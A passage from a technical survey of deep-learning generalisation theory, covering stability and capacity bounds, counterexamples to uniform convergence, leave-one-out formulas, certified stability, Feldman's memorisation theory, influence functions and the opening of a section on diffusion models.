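3. The first input activates only the first unit, the second input only the first two, and so on. We can therefore set the output weights one at a time. Each new weight corrects the output on one more input without changing the output on earlier ones.

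For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this network has 103,072 parameters. The Inception network in the experiment had 1.65 million.

### The consequence for uniform stability

A learner that fits noisy labels perfectly cannot have a small β, and the experiment shows that β is at least 0.9 for such networks. A network that perfectly fits random labels from ten classes gets every training example right. If one example is deleted and the network is retrained, it gets that example wrong with probability 0.9, because the label is independent of everything the retrained network has seen.

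The definition of β does not depend on where the data come from, so the same β applies when the labels are true. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem then gives an upper bound on the gap of more than 1.8, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1 when the loss is between 0 and 1.

For deterministic classifiers, the 0–1 loss already rules out useful uniform stability. This argument also covers randomized training and any loss that is 1 on wrong answers and close to 0 on the training examples.

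The argument does not show that the networks are sensitive to single examples when the labels are true. On-average stability does distinguish true labels from random ones, but only because it equals the expected gap between training and test error, which for Inception is about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. Zhang and colleagues say that this weakest kind of stability takes the data into account but has been difficult to use.

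### Why capacity bounds fail too

The VC dimension fails for a related reason, since it also assigns a single number to a class of networks, whatever the labels are. With yes-or-no labels, a class whose VC dimension d is below n/2 can produce at most half of the 2ⁿ labelings of n inputs. A class that can fit nearly every random labeling must therefore have d ≥ n/2, so the √(d/n) term in the VC bound is at least 0.7 before constants.

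Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels, which is almost what the experiment tested. If the class contains a network that fits each possible labeling, the complexity is 1, its largest possible value, and the resulting bound is useless.

Restricting the class to networks that training can reach does not make the bound useful if the restricted class has to cover all data sets at once, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains. If the reachable networks formed a simple class, the gap between their training and test errors would be small on random labels as well. Their test error on random labels is 90%, so their training error would have to be high too, but it is close to zero.

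### The dispute over what the experiment refuted

*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the random-label experiment ended attempts to explain deep learning with classical generalisation bounds. Fitting random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as fitting the true ones. The essay concludes that a complexity measure cannot be useful if it depends only on the class of networks and on properties of the training method that ignore the data. It applies this conclusion to the uniform-stability bound of Hardt, Recht and Singer. Hardt and Recht also helped run the random-label experiment.

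The verdict is correct for training runs long enough to fit random labels. The stability theorem is still true, though, and Hardt and colleagues claimed a small gap only for networks that train quickly. A run that stops as soon as it fits the true labels may be too short to fit random ones. If so, the experiment gives a lower limit on β that is smaller than 0.9.

One commenter objected that the essay treats very different theories as one. Newer theories of wide networks do not rely on the VC dimension, and one of them reproduces how networks generalise on handwritten digits. The commenter compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when researchers could only partly explain the sun. The essay's author answered that those physicists already knew the sun's composition and the likely source of its energy, while deep learning theory has only rudimentary equivalents. The author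 wants more theoretical research but does not expect the classical approach to work.

### Uniform convergence over the models that training finds

The random-label experiment did not rule out uniform convergence over only the networks that gradient descent reaches when given true labels. These may be a small set, such as networks with small weights, so many researchers proved bounds based on the size of the trained weights. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested several of these bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST digits with a batch size of one. As the number of examples n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43) but the bounds rose like n^0.68, so ten times as much data reduced the error by a factor of 2.7 and increased the bounds by a factor of 4.8. The bounds rose because the weights moved further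 from their starting values when there were more examples to fit. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

These bounds may not even rank networks correctly. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cites a comparison in which many of the complexity measures were negatively correlated with generalisation.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear example in which every two-sided uniform convergence bound fails. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal points in one direction for label +1 and in the opposite direction for label −1. The noise consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32. The learner starts with weights w = 0 and adds yx to w once for each training example. The signal is scaled so that it always contributes 4 to y(w·x).

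The noise weights are a signed sum of the n noise vectors in the training set. A new noise vector is almost at right angles to this sum, but each training noise vector is part of it. With D = 1,024n, the scores are:

| Example | Signal | Noise | y(w·x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, with standard deviation 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about +32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

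The training error is zero. A new example is misclassified only if its noise contributes less than −4, so the test error is about 0.003%. Uniform convergence still cannot give a useful bound on the test error.

1. Reverse the noise in every training example, and call the resulting data set S*. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S* is exactly as likely to occur as S.
2. A uniform convergence bound with probability 1 − δ may ignore some data sets, but their total probability must be at most δ. On all the others, it must cover every model that the learner returns from any of them.
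3. With δ = 0.05, the bound ignores S at most 5% of the time and S* at most 5% of the time. At least 90% of the time, it must cover both.
4. The model trained on S misclassifies all of S*, although its test error is only 0.003%. The bound on the difference must therefore be at least 0.9999.

Restricting the class further does not help, because the class already contains only models that the learner returns, and every one of them has a tiny test error.

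Leave-one-out error matches the test error here. Deleting a training example removes its noise vector from the weights, so its score falls from about 36 to about 4, which still has the correct sign. The leave-one-out error is therefore also about 0.003%. Uniform stability, however, fails in the same way as uniform convergence. If the test example is training example i with its noise reversed, the score is about −28 when the learner trained on example i and about 4 when it did not. Deleting example i therefore changes the loss from 1 to 0, so β is 1. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest stability as an alternative to uniform convergence, but their own example requires a form of stability that averages over test examples.

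Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network. The inputs were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1, and the label was the sphere each point was on. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned the task, and its test error fell like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. Its decision boundary lay between the spheres in most places but bulged around the training points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated close to the training data.

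Defenders of uniform convergence can reply that the failure is in one direction only: the model does much worse on S* than on new data. We mostly want to rule out the opposite, a test error far above the training error. In this example the test error is at most 0.003%, so it can't exceed the training error by more than 0.003 percentage points. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limitation, but point out that existing techniques bound both directions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites other learnable problems in which one-directional uniform convergence also fails, and proves that it fails in a case of linear regression where earlier work had only conjectured this.

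Another reply is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler model in place of the trained one. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few parameters and a good bound. That bound does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* describes two results from 2020 that make uniform convergence work, either by using such a substitute or by restricting the setting. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), makes clear that the negative result is also limited to training without explicit regularisation.

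### Limits on every formula

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that when the class is large compared with the sample, no formula that uses only the trained model and its training set can estimate the test error accurately in every case. An example with d = 2,000 and n = 1,000 shows why.

1. Take 2,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Choose the true labels by coin flips and draw 1,000 training examples.
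2. One learner picks at random among the labelings that fit the training set. It has not seen at least 1,000 of the inputs and gets about half of those wrong, so its test error is at least about 25%.
3. A second learner has a favourite labeling, which it returns whenever that labeling fits the training set. Suppose the favourite happens to be the true labeling. Its test error is then zero.
4. In both cases, the formula receives a random labeling and a random training set that agrees with it. It cannot distinguish the two cases, so its estimate is wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

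Gastpar and colleagues think this result covers bounds based on the VC dimension, the size of the weights and flatness. They acknowledge that others may disagree, for example because a bound can be useful without being accurate in every case.

A formula that also depends on the learner, such as a stability bound, can do better. For instance, if the learner always returns the same model, that model's training error is a good estimate of its test error. But Gastpar and colleagues showed that learning some problems well still conflicts with having an accurate estimate for all of them.

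In the main example, each input is a string of D random bits, and the label says whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Any two such parity rules disagree on half of all inputs. Suppose a learner with n examples, where n is less than D, prefers rules that use only the first n positions. For about 29% of possible sets of training inputs, exactly one of these rules fits, whatever the labels are. The learner's test error is then zero if the true rule uses only those positions, and one half if it doesn't. If we choose the true rule at random from either kind, the labels have the same distribution in both cases, so any estimate of the test error from the training data must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. If the two cases are equally likely, the estimate is wrong by at least that much at least 14% of the time.

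With 11 possible labels instead of two, any estimate is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, while guessing by coin flip would fail with probability 0.5.

The same researchers have since shown that the test error of a sufficiently stable learner can be estimated accurately. One simple method is to set aside part of the training set, train on the rest and test on the part set aside. If removing those examples hardly changes the test error, the result is also a good estimate for the model trained on everything. The parity learner is not stable in this sense. When it has just enough examples to identify the true rule, removing one leaves two of its preferred rules that fit the rest, and picking the wrong one raises the test error from zero to one half.

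### Leave-one-out error in closed form

These negative results leave room for measures of sensitivity that depend on the actual data. For some learners, we can compute the leave-one-out error exactly without retraining. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel interpolator predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between the new input and each training input, and chooses the weights to fit every training label exactly. If K is the n × n matrix of similarities between the training inputs and y is the list of labels, the weights are K⁻¹y. The error on example i when the learner trains without it is

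yᵢ − prediction for xᵢ without example i = [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let r be the left-out error. Train without example i, and call the resulting predictor f. Now change the label of example i from yᵢ to f's own prediction, yᵢ − r.
2. On this altered data set, f fits all n labels and gives example i a weight of zero. Since the weights that fit n labels are unique when K has an inverse, entry i of K⁻¹ times the altered labels is zero.
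3. Changing label i by −r changes that entry by −r[K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ. So [K⁻¹y]ᵢ − r[K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ = 0, which gives the formula.

Suppose the training inputs form pairs, such as two photographs of the same object. The similarity is 1 between an input and itself, 0.8 between the two members of a pair, and 0 between inputs from different pairs. If one member of a pair is left out of training, its predicted label is 0.8 times its partner's label.

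| Labels within a pair | Left-out error r | Sign of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 0.2 | correct |
| +1 and −1 | 1.8 | wrong |

No left-out prediction has the wrong sign if the true labels always agree within a pair, but half of the predictions do if the labels are random. The matrix K and the training error are the same in both cases, so a measure that doesn't depend on the labels also has the same value in both.

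Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, applied the formula to neural networks in the "kernel regime". Under certain conditions, very wide networks train almost like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. In this regime, the leave-one-out error was an efficient substitute for test error. It distinguished true from random labels and captured transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it learned on another task.

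It also reproduced double descent, in which the test error rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, then falls again as the network grows. The formula can produce this peak because K can be almost zero in some direction v when the two numbers are about equal. If this direction dominates K⁻¹, the left-out error is about (v·y)/vᵢ. For 100 examples, a typical entry of v is 0.1, so a label component of size 1 along v produces a left-out error of about 10.

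The closed form gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. It applies to the kernel approximation, so it does not cover networks whose internal features change substantially during training.

### Certified stability

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* computes guaranteed limits on sensitivity for networks trained by gradient descent, starting from the observed training set. It uses Abstract Gradient Training, which keeps an interval for every weight in place of a single number. The interval contains every value the weight could take if someone replaced up to k training examples with anything.

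1. All runs share the same starting weights, so each interval begins as a single point.
2. At each step, interval arithmetic gives the possible range of every gradient. For example, a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 times an input of 2 gives a value between 1.8 and 2.2. A replaced example may have any gradient that clipping allows.
3. These ranges widen the intervals for the weights, which in turn widen the ranges at the next step.
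4. After training, the method passes a test example through the network with interval weights. The width of the resulting range of losses limits how much the replacements can change the loss on that example.

Suppose each step averages over 500 examples, the step size is 0.05, and clipping keeps every entry of each example's gradient between -0.1 and 0.1. Replacing one example then directly changes a weight by at most 0.00002 per step, or 0.004 over 200 steps. Wider intervals also affect later gradients, which adds to this change.

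The learner's sensitivity on one training set doesn't bound the expected gap, because the learner may be much more sensitive on other training sets. The method therefore finds an upper limit Uₖ on the sensitivity for every training set within k replacements of the observed one. B is the largest value of Uₖ × e^(−k/√n) over all k. If each Uₖ were the exact maximum sensitivity, replacing one example would change the logarithm of B by at most 1/√n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. With 95% probability, the expected gap is at most 3.9B.

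The discount avoids the difficulty with random labels. Giving 500 examples random yes-or-no labels changes about 250 of the labels, and for k = 250 the discount factor is about 0.00001. But the final bound can still be loose. If the sensitivity is C/n for the observed training set and grows in proportion to k + 1, then for n = 500 the bound is about 33 times C/n.

The networks in the experiments were small. Most had one hidden layer of 16 units and trained on 500 examples, with these tasks:

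- telling odd from even MNIST digits, after compressing each image to 50 numbers
- telling animals from vehicles in ImageNet pictures, using features from a fixed, previously trained network
- detecting hate speech in tweets, using features from fixed language models such as Gemma-4-E2B

For the last two tasks, the guarantee covers only the small network trained on top of the features, not the training of the large model that produces them.

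The bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than other fully proven bounds, and similar to unproven numerical approximations. Computing limits for 100 values of k took two to four seconds. The bounds became looser with more layers and longer training, because the intervals keep widening. In a test on two-dimensional data, the input with the greatest sensitivity was usually far from any data, which illustrates why a worst case over all inputs is so pessimistic.

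Sample size also limits how tight the bounds can be. The version that averages over test examples estimates that average from a separate validation set, which has 1,000 examples in the image experiments. With 100 values of k and the discount above, the allowance for estimation error alone adds up to about 0.07 times the range of the loss. The same 1,000 examples could measure a finished classifier's test error directly, to within about 0.04. The certificate instead proves that the training procedure is insensitive to its data. It bounds the expected gap, and the version for one particular model's gap is considerably looser.

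### What stability leaves unexplained

Even a tight stability bound would not explain why a network's training error is low on real data. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the definition of stability does not favour any kind of model over another. For example, a stable learner for yes-or-no labels can be turned into a second learner using any fixed rule that marks some inputs. The second learner flips the labels of the marked training inputs, trains the first learner on the result, then flips its predictions on marked inputs. The two learners are equally stable, but the second does as badly on the true labels as the first would on the flipped ones.

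The choice between such learners must come from an inductive bias, a preference for some models over others that does not come from the data. Suppose an unknown function maps the integers from 0 to 18 to integers in the same range, and we observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible values at 0 occurs in exactly 19¹⁵ of them, so the observations don't favor any of them. Most people would still guess that the function maps 0 to 0. Past experience with similar problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because the same count applies to the sequence of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for short computer programs that have access to all the information already available. The ideal form of this method cannot be computed, and they cite only preliminary evidence that modern AI systems approximate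 it.

The same counting argument applies to the stability of networks that can fit any labels. Averaged over all ways of labelling the unseen inputs with ten classes, every learner has an error of 0.9 on them. If its training error is always zero, the average gap between its test and training error is also 0.9, and by the exchange identity its average sensitivity to replacing a training example is 0.9 too. The sensitivity can be small on real photographs only if, among the models that fit the training set, training tends to select ones that also predict the true labels of unseen photographs.

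## Measured sensitivity: memorisation of rare examples

An average sensitivity of 0.2 could mean that every training example matters a little, or that a fifth of them matter completely and the rest not at all. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman (2019) defined a score that measures sensitivity to each example separately. He also argued that on many kinds of data, a learner must be highly sensitive to some examples to reach the best possible accuracy.

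### The memorisation score

For a training set S and one of its examples, i, the score is

P(right on example i after training on S) − P(right on example i after training on S without i)

where the probabilities are over the learner's random choices, such as the starting weights of a network. A photograph of a cat with the label "dog" will usually score close to 1, because a network predicts "dog" only if it has trained on that label. A typical photograph of a dog scores close to 0, because the other examples are enough to predict its label.

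The average score follows from two quantities defined at the start.

1. The first probability, averaged over all n examples, is 1 minus the training error.
2. The second, averaged in the same way, is 1 minus the leave-one-out error.
3. Subtracting, the average score equals the leave-one-out error minus the training error.

This holds for every training set. The expected leave-one-out error is the expected test error after n − 1 examples, so the expected average score equals the generalisation gap, apart from the usually negligible effect of having one example fewer. (Feldman's paper prints this identity with the sign of the gap reversed.)

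A network with zero training error and 20% test error therefore has an average score near 0.2. If no score is negative, at least one example in nine scores above 0.1, and at most 40% score 0.5 or more. The identity doesn't determine how the scores are spread within these limits. Every example could score 0.2, if networks trained without it misclassified it in a fifth of runs.

### Why it can pay to fit a single example

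Feldman observes that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subgroups, which differ in species, pose and background. Many subgroups are so rare that a training set contains only one example of each, or none.

A small case, adapted from one of Feldman's, has 1,000 training examples. Half of all data comes from 500 uncommon subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half comes from 500,000 very rare subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. A coin flip decides each subgroup's yes-or-no label, so one subgroup's label gives no information about another's.

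| | Uncommon subgroups | Very rare subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number with exactly one training example | 184 | 500 |
| Share of new data that comes from those subgroups | 18.4% | 0.05% |

Suppose two learners both predict the known label for any subgroup with two or more training examples and guess on subgroups they have never seen. The learners differ only on "singletons", the training examples that are alone in their subgroup.

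| Learner | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits singletons | 0% | 34.2% | 34.2 points |
| Guesses on singletons | 34.2% | 43.4% | 9.2 points |

The learner that does not fit singletons has a much smaller gap but a higher test error, because it also guesses on new members of the 184 uncommon subgroups. Fitting the 500 singletons from very rare subgroups lowers the test error by only 0.025 percentage points. But how common a subgroup is cannot be determined from a single example, so the learner cannot fit only the useful singletons.

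Feldman's general theorem puts a price on each singleton:

expected test error ≥ lowest possible expected error + τ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that exactly one training example came from it. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup, τ is the expected value of α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ divided by the expected value of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹.

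1. The labels carry no information about frequencies. After seeing the training set, every subgroup with one example therefore has the same expected frequency, τ.
2. A learner that predicts the wrong label for such a subgroup adds τ to its expected test error. One that predicts the right label adds nothing.
3. On unseen subgroups, no learner can do better than to predict the most probable label, and this part of the error doesn't depend on which singletons the learner fits.

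In the example τ is 0.00027. The second learner gets about 342 singletons wrong, and 342 × 0.00027 is the 9.2 points it loses.

In a Zipf distribution, which is more realistic, the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons. For yes-or-no labels, the lowest possible error is 8.5%, and guessing on the singletons adds 4 percentage points.

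### What the theory assumes

The most important assumption is that subgroups with a frequency of around 1/n make up a substantial share of the data. Having many singletons is not enough. Suppose we replace the 500 uncommon subgroups with 25 common ones, each with a frequency of 2%. The training set will contain about 20 examples of each, so almost all singletons will come from the very rare subgroups. There will still be about 500 singletons, but guessing on them raises the test error by only 0.025 percentage points. Feldman proves more generally that if the frequencies have a wide enough gap around 1/n, a learner can leave singletons unfitted with almost no increase in test error.

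The theory also assumes that the learner doesn't know which subgroups are common. Feldman's model draws each subgroup's frequency at random from a fixed list, then scales the frequencies to add up to 1.

A singleton's score is high only if the learner also cannot predict its label from the other examples. If it can, it gets the label right even without training on the singleton, and the score is low. The labels need not be truly random, since a pattern the learner cannot find in practice has the same effect.

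Finally, fitting an example must change the predictions for the rest of its subgroup. Otherwise, a learner could change its predictions on the exact training inputs without changing its test error. Nearest-neighbour rules meet this condition when subgroups form tight clusters, and Feldman proves that large-margin linear classifiers meet it when subgroups point in sufficiently different directions. For deep networks, it is a plausible assumption.

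The labels may be noisy. If the observed label of a singleton is more likely to be correct than any other label by a margin κ, not fitting it increases the error by at least κτ. To reach the lowest error, a learner then has to fit some wrong labels too.

### Thousands of networks trained on random subsets

The theory predicts that real data sets contain memorised examples that each help on a few similar test examples. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) looks for them, which requires scoring every training example. For a data set of 50,000 examples, retraining without each one in turn would take about five million runs to reach a standard error of 0.1.

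Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so any given example is in the training set of about 70% of the networks. Its estimated score is the share of those networks that classify it correctly minus the share of the remaining networks that do. The same networks are used to score every example. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on a given example and 1,200 are not, so the standard error is at most about 0.017. Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 networks each for the MNIST digits and for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

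This procedure estimates the average effect of adding an example to a random 70% of the data, which differs slightly from the effect of removing it from the full training set. Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs, and a network gets both right if it has trained on either and both wrong otherwise. Deleting one has no effect, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0. But 30% of the networks that lack one photograph also lack the other, so the subset method gives each a score of about 0.3. Networks trained on less data are also less accurate; on CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 72.3% with 70% of the data and about 76% with all of it. If the networks fit their training data perfectly, the average estimated score is close to 0.28, while the average leave-one-out score is close to 0.24.

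About 32% of ImageNet training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100 scored above 0.25. MNIST had few high scores, as the theory would predict for a data set with little variety and many examples per class. Examples with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

### What the memorised examples are worth

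Removing the 32% of ImageNet examples with the highest scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. So these examples are more useful than average, even though they include the mislabelled ones. But the difference is modest, and the comparison tests the theory only indirectly, because it measures the accuracy lost by removing the examples, while the theory concerns the accuracy lost by keeping them in the training set without fitting their labels.

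In a more specific test, Feldman and Zhang used the same networks to estimate how much each training example raised the chance of a correct answer on each test example. They selected pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised that chance by at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
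| Different test examples in them | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test examples with only one such training example | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then removed the training examples in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Removing 30% of the data at random lowers accuracy by about 3.7 points, so these examples matter far more than the same number chosen at random. Nearly all of the loss, 2.38 of the 2.54 points, came from the 888 matched test examples, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

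In most pairs, the two images look alike. When the effect was above 0.4, the images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which Feldman and Zhang attribute to how the data were collected. Such pairs inflate the measured value of memorisation, since new photographs from another source would rarely match a training image so closely. But more than 80% of the effects were below 0.4, and most of those pairs show similar images that were taken separately.

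The results were repeatable. Two independent sets of 2,000 networks on CIFAR-100 produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs from each set also appeared in the other. Other network designs with similar accuracy gave similar scores.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method, but it failed. They trained one network on all the data, kept its internal features fixed and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 examples with scores above 0.25, instead of 18,099. Every example had already shaped the fixed features, even those left out when retraining the last layer, so measuring sensitivity to an example requires removing it from the whole of training.

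### Later tests of the long-tail theory

The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* concludes that experiments on images and text support the theory. The text experiments come from *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which estimated the scores with influence functions instead of retraining.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) repeated the subset method on a set of digit images in which 9s were rare. It trained 100 networks on 80% subsets and measured the change in loss rather than in accuracy. Including a rare example in training lowered the loss on that example by 2.41 on average and by 80.38 at most. The ten examples with the largest changes each occurred only once in the training set. The standard deviation across examples was 7.54, so a few examples account for much of the average.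 Each example was left out of only about 20 networks, so the individual values are imprecise.

A high score alone doesn't show that an example is useful. *APEX* (2026) cites work that separates atypical but valid examples from noisy ones, two kinds that networks learn differently. Feldman's theory explains why a learner may have to fit both, but someone cleaning a data set would want to keep the atypical examples and discard the mislabelled ones.

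Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to suppress memorisation during training. This is closer to what the theory describes than removing examples is. They gave every training image an extra random label and added a small output layer, trained to predict that label from the network's features. The layer can do this only if the features identify individual images. For a network trained on the true ImageNet labels, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly by the end of training. They then penalised features that made these predictions possible.

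On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell. Both changes narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so the average memorisation score fell too. This shows that a network can memorise more than is useful in ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, however, even small penalties lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when the training set contains too few examples of some kinds of image, in line with Feldman's account.

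But the CIFAR-100 result doesn't cleanly test that account. Training accuracy stayed the same while test accuracy fell, so the gap between them grew, and by the identity above the average memorisation score must have risen. The penalty made images harder to identify from the features, but it didn't stop the network from fitting their labels.

Feldman's theory covers only the memorisation of labels, but *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* describes prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details. Not every kind of model memorises rare examples preferentially. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds that these image generators memorise rare samples later in training than typical ones.

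### Influence functions

Training thousands of networks is impossible for large models, so researchers often estimate the effect of deleting an example from a single trained model. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, do this by asking how the trained weights would move if the example counted slightly less. They then extend that rate of change to a complete deletion. The estimated change in the loss on a test example is

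(1/n) × (gradient on the test example) · H⁻¹ (gradient on the deleted example)

where H is the matrix of curvatures of the average training loss.

The influence function's estimate is good in simple problems. If a learner predicts with the mean m of 100 observations, deleting observation yᵢ moves the mean by (m − yᵢ)/99, and the influence function gives (m − yᵢ)/100. The estimate is less accurate when a large group is deleted. Suppose 50 of the observations lie 1 above the mean and 50 lie 1 below. Deleting the upper 50 moves the mean by −1, but their influences sum to −0.5. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) attributes this error to the linear approximation, which ignores interactions between the deleted examples.

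The formula requires the weights to be at a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, but deep networks usually stop before reaching a minimum and often have directions with zero or negative curvature, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*. Adding a constant to H makes it invertible but changes what the formula estimates. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) cites evidence that influence functions approximate leave-one-out retraining poorly. They more closely approximate the effect of starting from the trained network and raising the loss on the deleted example, while keeping the weights and the other predictions near their present values.

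Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of influence functions on GPT-2-type language models. They removed all training sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or expressed a certain fact, then retrained to check that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact, and the results varied with the task, model size and version used.

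### The noise of retraining

Even exact retraining does not clearly show the effect of a single example, because two runs on identical data produce different networks. Suppose a network gets a certain test image right in half of all runs, whether or not it has trained on example i. One run with the example and one without will disagree about the image half the time, although the example has no effect. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.01 takes 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, report that the same example can appear critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. They treat influence as a statistical test of whether an example's effect can be distinguished from this random variation.

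*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole range of outcomes with and without an example. In a small regression problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction at a certain input only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, so comparing averages alone would largely miss that point's importance.

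Another option is to hold the starting weights and data order fixed, as Hardt, Recht and Singer did when they compared pairs of networks, and ask how one particular network would have turned out with different data. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) answer this by working backwards through every step of the training run and computing exactly how the final loss changes with the weight given to each example.

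They tested the predictions by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. Much of the earlier inaccuracy therefore came from poor approximations of the influence function, not from using a linear estimate. The predictions became less accurate when more of the data was removed, up to 20%, as expected of a linear estimate.

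For each test example, the method needs three to five times as much computation as training the model, although *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many test examples together. The method also requires smooth training, in which small changes in the weight of an example have steady effects. Standard training often isn't smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that the validity of the predictions depends on the training recipe.

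Methods that accurately estimate the effect of deleting random groups of examples may be less accurate for single examples, whose effects are much smaller. *RL-IF* (2026) tested single deletions in FrozenLake, a small game in which a program learns by trial and error. With 256 retraining runs, the correlation between estimated and measured effects ranged from 0.46 to 0.69 across three methods. Deletions are harder to analyse in this setting because they also change the data the program collects afterwards.

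### Low sensitivity is sufficient but not necessary

These measurements are consistent with the stability theorems. A learner with low sensitivity has a small gap between training and test error, and the networks with many high memorisation scores do have large gaps. But a more stable learner is not necessarily more accurate.

Feldman points out that minimising a standard bound can lead to this mistake. In the case with 1,000 training examples, fitting one more singleton lowers the expected training error by 0.5/n, since a guess would be right half the time. A bound based on Rademacher complexity adds at least 1/n for each label that the learner can memorise. Minimising the sum of the training error and this penalty would leave every singleton unfitted, although fitting them all gives the lowest test error.

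The leave-one-out error ranks the two learners correctly. It is about 43.4% for the learner that refuses singletons and 34.2% for the other. The difference comes from subgroups with two training examples. Leaving one out makes the other a singleton, so the learner that refuses singletons has to guess.

Limiting every individual score can also raise test error. If no score in this example may exceed 0.1, a learner can be right on at most 60% of the singletons on average, and its test error is at least 41.5%. Stability theory guarantees that its gap is at most about 10 percentage points, but its test error is at least 7 points higher than that of the learner that fits every singleton.

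A small test error limits the average sensitivity of a network that fits its training data. With zero training error and 1% test error, the average memorisation score must be about 0.01. But one example in a hundred can have a score of 1, and a single such example makes a bound based on uniform stability useless.

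## Diffusion models: when the best fit reproduces the training data

A classifier can fit every training label and still predict new labels well. But the training loss of a diffusion model, which generates images, sound or text, has a single minimiser, and a generator that uses it can only return training examples. Diffusion models produce new images only because real networks don't reach that minimum.

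### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model uses a network trained to remove noise from images. Each training image x is a list of pixel values, and the noise is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ added to each value. The network, called a denoiser, receives the noisy image y and returns an estimate of x. Its loss is the squared distance between the estimate and x, averaged over the training images, the noise and many values of σ. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and moves in small steps towards the denoiser's estimate while σ falls to zero.

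The method works because a good denoiser also reveals the score, which is the direction in which the log of the probability density of noisy images rises fastest. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, credit the formula to work by Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961:

score at y = (average clean image given y − y) / σ²

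1. The density of noisy images at y is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean image x.
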